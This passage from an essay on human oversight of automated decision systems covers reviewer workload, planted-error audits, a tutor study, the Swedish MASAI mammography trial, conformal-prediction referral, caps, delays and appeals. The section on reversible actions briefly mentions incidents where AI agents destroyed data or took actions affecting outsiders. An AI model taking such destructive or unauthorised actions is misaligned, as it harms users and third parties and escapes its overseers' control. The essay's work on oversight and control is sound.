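Green would keep the reviewers but require an agency to justify a system before adopting it. The agency would have to publish its reasons and experimental evidence that people can oversee that particular system, then win approval from the public or an elected body. Under this rule, Australia's welfare agency would have had to defend income averaging before it sent any debt notices. The approval could become a formality too, if nobody examined the experiments. Green also raises an objection that no oversight design can answer, which is that even perfect reviewers would not settle whether the police should use facial recognition at all.

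### Twelve reviewers or two

Suppose an agency's software makes 1,000 decisions a day and a proper check of each takes five minutes. Checking them all would take about 83 hours, or 12 reviewers working seven hours each. Two reviewers working the same hours would have about 50 seconds per case.

The two reviewers could instead check 168 cases properly and leave the rest unchecked. The table is based on the assumptions that 40 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and that a five-minute check catches 60% of errors.

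| Arrangement | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|
| Twelve reviewers check every case for five minutes | 24 |
| Two reviewers check 168 random cases for five minutes | 4 |
| Two reviewers check 168 cases chosen so that they contain half the errors | 12 |
| Two reviewers check every case for 50 seconds | Unknown |

The 50-second check would need a catch rate above 10% to beat the random sample, and above 30% to beat the targeted one. It may not reach either rate if reviewers need several minutes to compare a decision with the documents it was based on.

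At €50 an hour, the 12 reviewers would cost €4,200 a day, or €175 for each error they catch. If only 1% of decisions were wrong and the catch rate stayed the same, each caught error would cost €700. That is a low price for preventing an eviction but a high one for preventing a delay to a €20 payment.

Reviewers who are short of time may not focus on the cases that matter most. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of mistake they thought the AI was likely to make.

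### How to tell whether reviewers are checking

An organisation can look at how often reviewers override the software, how long they spend on each case, and how they respond to errors planted on purpose. The share of outputs they override is

**override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × w**

where w is again the share of right outputs that they wrongly overrule. If 4% of outputs are wrong, an override rate of 3% could come from a reviewer who catches 75% of the errors and never overrules a right output. It could also come from a reviewer who overrides 3% of cases at random. Some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if staff agree with the software too often. Green replies that people's overrides often make decisions worse, so more of them is no proof of better review.

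The time reviewers spend on each case can show that they could not have reviewed it properly. If the documents take two minutes to read and the typical review lasts 20 seconds, most reviewers are not reading them. A record of which documents they open is better evidence. Long review times prove little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

A supervisor can directly measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by mixing outputs known to be wrong into the day's cases and making sure that none of them takes effect. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about 1% of the time, so five are enough to cast serious doubt on someone who misses them all. Measuring the catch rate takes more planted errors, and even 20 give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches 12 of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 36% to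 81%.

The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. The extreme doses in the intensive-care simulation may have had this effect. The supervisor also needs to know the right answer, so nobody could plant an error in a prediction of who will reoffend, although it would be easy to plant a wrong date of birth or someone else's conviction.

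### Three months of oversight work

Reviewers also need a reason to keep checking the system's output. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant in a university statistics course for three months. The assistant handled 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

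The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They did not know whether their comments changed anything. For two months the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. The researchers used the comments once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions.

The tutors also had no shared standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't solve this, because someone in charge has to decide what the assistant ought to do. Until someone does, planted errors would be of little use, since the tutors could not agree on which outputs were wrong.

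In week nine the researchers also changed the interface. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to review and sharing interesting ones with colleagues, but still doubted that their work mattered. The study was small and low-stakes, and it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. Still, it suggests that a benefits agency or hospital could cheaply improve oversight by regularly telling reviewers what happened to the errors they reported.

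### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's advice make that first decision without its influence. Green cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that such a step can improve decisions made with AI. The results for apartment prices and intensive-care doses are consistent with this, since people who had already committed to an answer handled bad advice better. But according to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case first seems to reduce the influence of the advice only partly, and makes them like the system less.

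The main drawback of this method is that it saves no work. In the staffing example, people would still have to decide all 1,000 cases themselves. The method suits decisions that someone would make anyway, such as sentencing. Htin suggests that judges enter their reasoning before the software displays a risk score, and that the software then prompt them to reconcile any difference.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. The software could add cases to the discussion but not remove any, so when it missed a cancer, the patient was no worse off than if the hospital had not used it.

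### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Much stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. The analysis excluded 19 of them. The women enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

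In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also gave the radiologists advice as they read. Sánchez reports these results:

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
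| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, which works out at about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two.

Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance because the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to check that these cancers did not become noticeably more common with AI support, and they did not. Fewer of them were invasive in the AI group (75 compared with 89), but the trial did not test this difference statistically.

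The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret because it came mostly from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

In the trial, radiologists did far less reading and found more cancers, with no increase in false alarms. Every mammogram still went to at least one radiologist, so a woman given a wrongly low risk score lost only her second reader. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from assigning readings by risk and how much came from the AI's advice.

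The advice may carry its own risks. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested radiologists on 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. After discussing the cases, they found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. But they also correctly cleared 86% of the women without cancer with AI and only 67% without it. In the original screening, other radiologists had cleared 98%. Knowing that cancer was common in the test probably made the readers unusually suspicious, and the AI, calibrated for ordinary screening, may have brought their judgments closer to normal. If so, the result conflicts less with the Swedish trial than it first appears to.

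Other hospitals can't simply copy the Swedish thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. Twelve sites also ran the software on new patients without using its results in their care. The new mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the alarm threshold needed adjusting.

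### Sending uncertain cases to people

Software can also refer cases to people when its predictions are uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the software decides; otherwise, a person chooses among the answers. On certain tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate.

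When a system offers a person a set of possible answers and is set to include the right one 95% of the time, up to 50 sets in every 1,000 can still omit it. A person who may choose only from the set can't correct those cases, and if the set's only answer is wrong, nobody reviews it. Confident mistakes, such as those of a model that relies on a shortcut, are therefore the most likely to go uncorrected.

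An agency can guard against this by reserving some review time for cases the software rated as high-confidence. In the staffing example, two reviewers could use 148 of their 168 daily checks for uncertain cases and 20 for randomly chosen high-confidence ones. After 15 working days, they would have checked 300 high-confidence cases. If they judged those cases reliably and found no errors, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such decisions were wrong.

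### Delays, caps and reversible actions

An organisation can also limit what the software can do before anyone intervenes, and such limits still work when reviewers catch nothing. Sterz and colleagues list ways to stop a system, undo its decisions or slow its output, but do not test them. The case for these limits rests mainly on reasoning and incidents, because the experiments described so far varied what people saw, not what the software could do.

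A **cap** limits how many decisions take effect before a person has to approve more. If software normally stops 40 benefit payments a day and a data fault makes it try to stop 500, a cap of 60 would spare 440 people on the first day and alert the staff. The cap would not help if the fault raised the number only to 55. It also would not have prevented Robodebt, because the government intended to send so many notices.

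A **delay** gives people time to object, but it can be expensive. Suppose four of the 40 daily stoppages are wrong and each payment is €200 a week. Waiting two weeks would mean paying €14,400 to the 36 people who are no longer eligible. That is €3,600 for each wrong stoppage prevented, assuming all four people object in time and the agency recovers none of the money. The expense may be justified if a missed payment leads to eviction. In an emergency such as septic shock, waiting could be fatal.

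Limiting agents to reversible actions often takes less work than overseeing them in real time. A coding agent can move files to an archive that it has no permission to empty, and an office agent can draft messages for a person to send. Either limit would have reduced the harm in some of the incidents where agents destroyed data or took actions that affected outsiders. Gaube and colleagues write that people may be unable to oversee several interacting AI systems in real time, so developers may need to build in limits before release.

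### Notice and appeal

The person a decision affects can also act as an overseer. Claimants usually know their own income better than any reviewer does, and they have a strong motive to correct a mistake. But they tend to lack both power and knowledge of what the software did. Green notes that people often receive no notice of an automated decision and have no meaningful way to inspect or challenge it.

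Even people who know about a decision seldom appeal, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed. People who aren't given reasons can't tell whether an appeal is worth the trouble. Others are too ill, have lost the documents or need the money sooner than an appeal could deliver it. Where the rules bar new evidence, as they did for South Africa's grant, appealing has little point.

In the invented benefits agency, staff correct 400 wrong decisions a year and miss 3,600. If 12% of the people affected appeal and 80% of them succeed, much as in Medicare Advantage, appeals correct about 346 more. If clear notices and a simple form raised the share who appeal to 40%, appeals would correct 1,152, nearly three times as many as the staff do. If the agency also waited after sending the notice, people could appeal before the decision took effect.

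Appeals correct only the errors that people have a reason to report. Nobody appeals against a benefit paid by mistake, and a patient with a wrongly low risk score will probably never hear of it. Appeals also favour people with the time and confidence to use them. An agency can reduce this unfairness by treating each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. If one person wins because the software counted a loan as income, the agency can search its records for the same error and correct those decisions without waiting for complaints.
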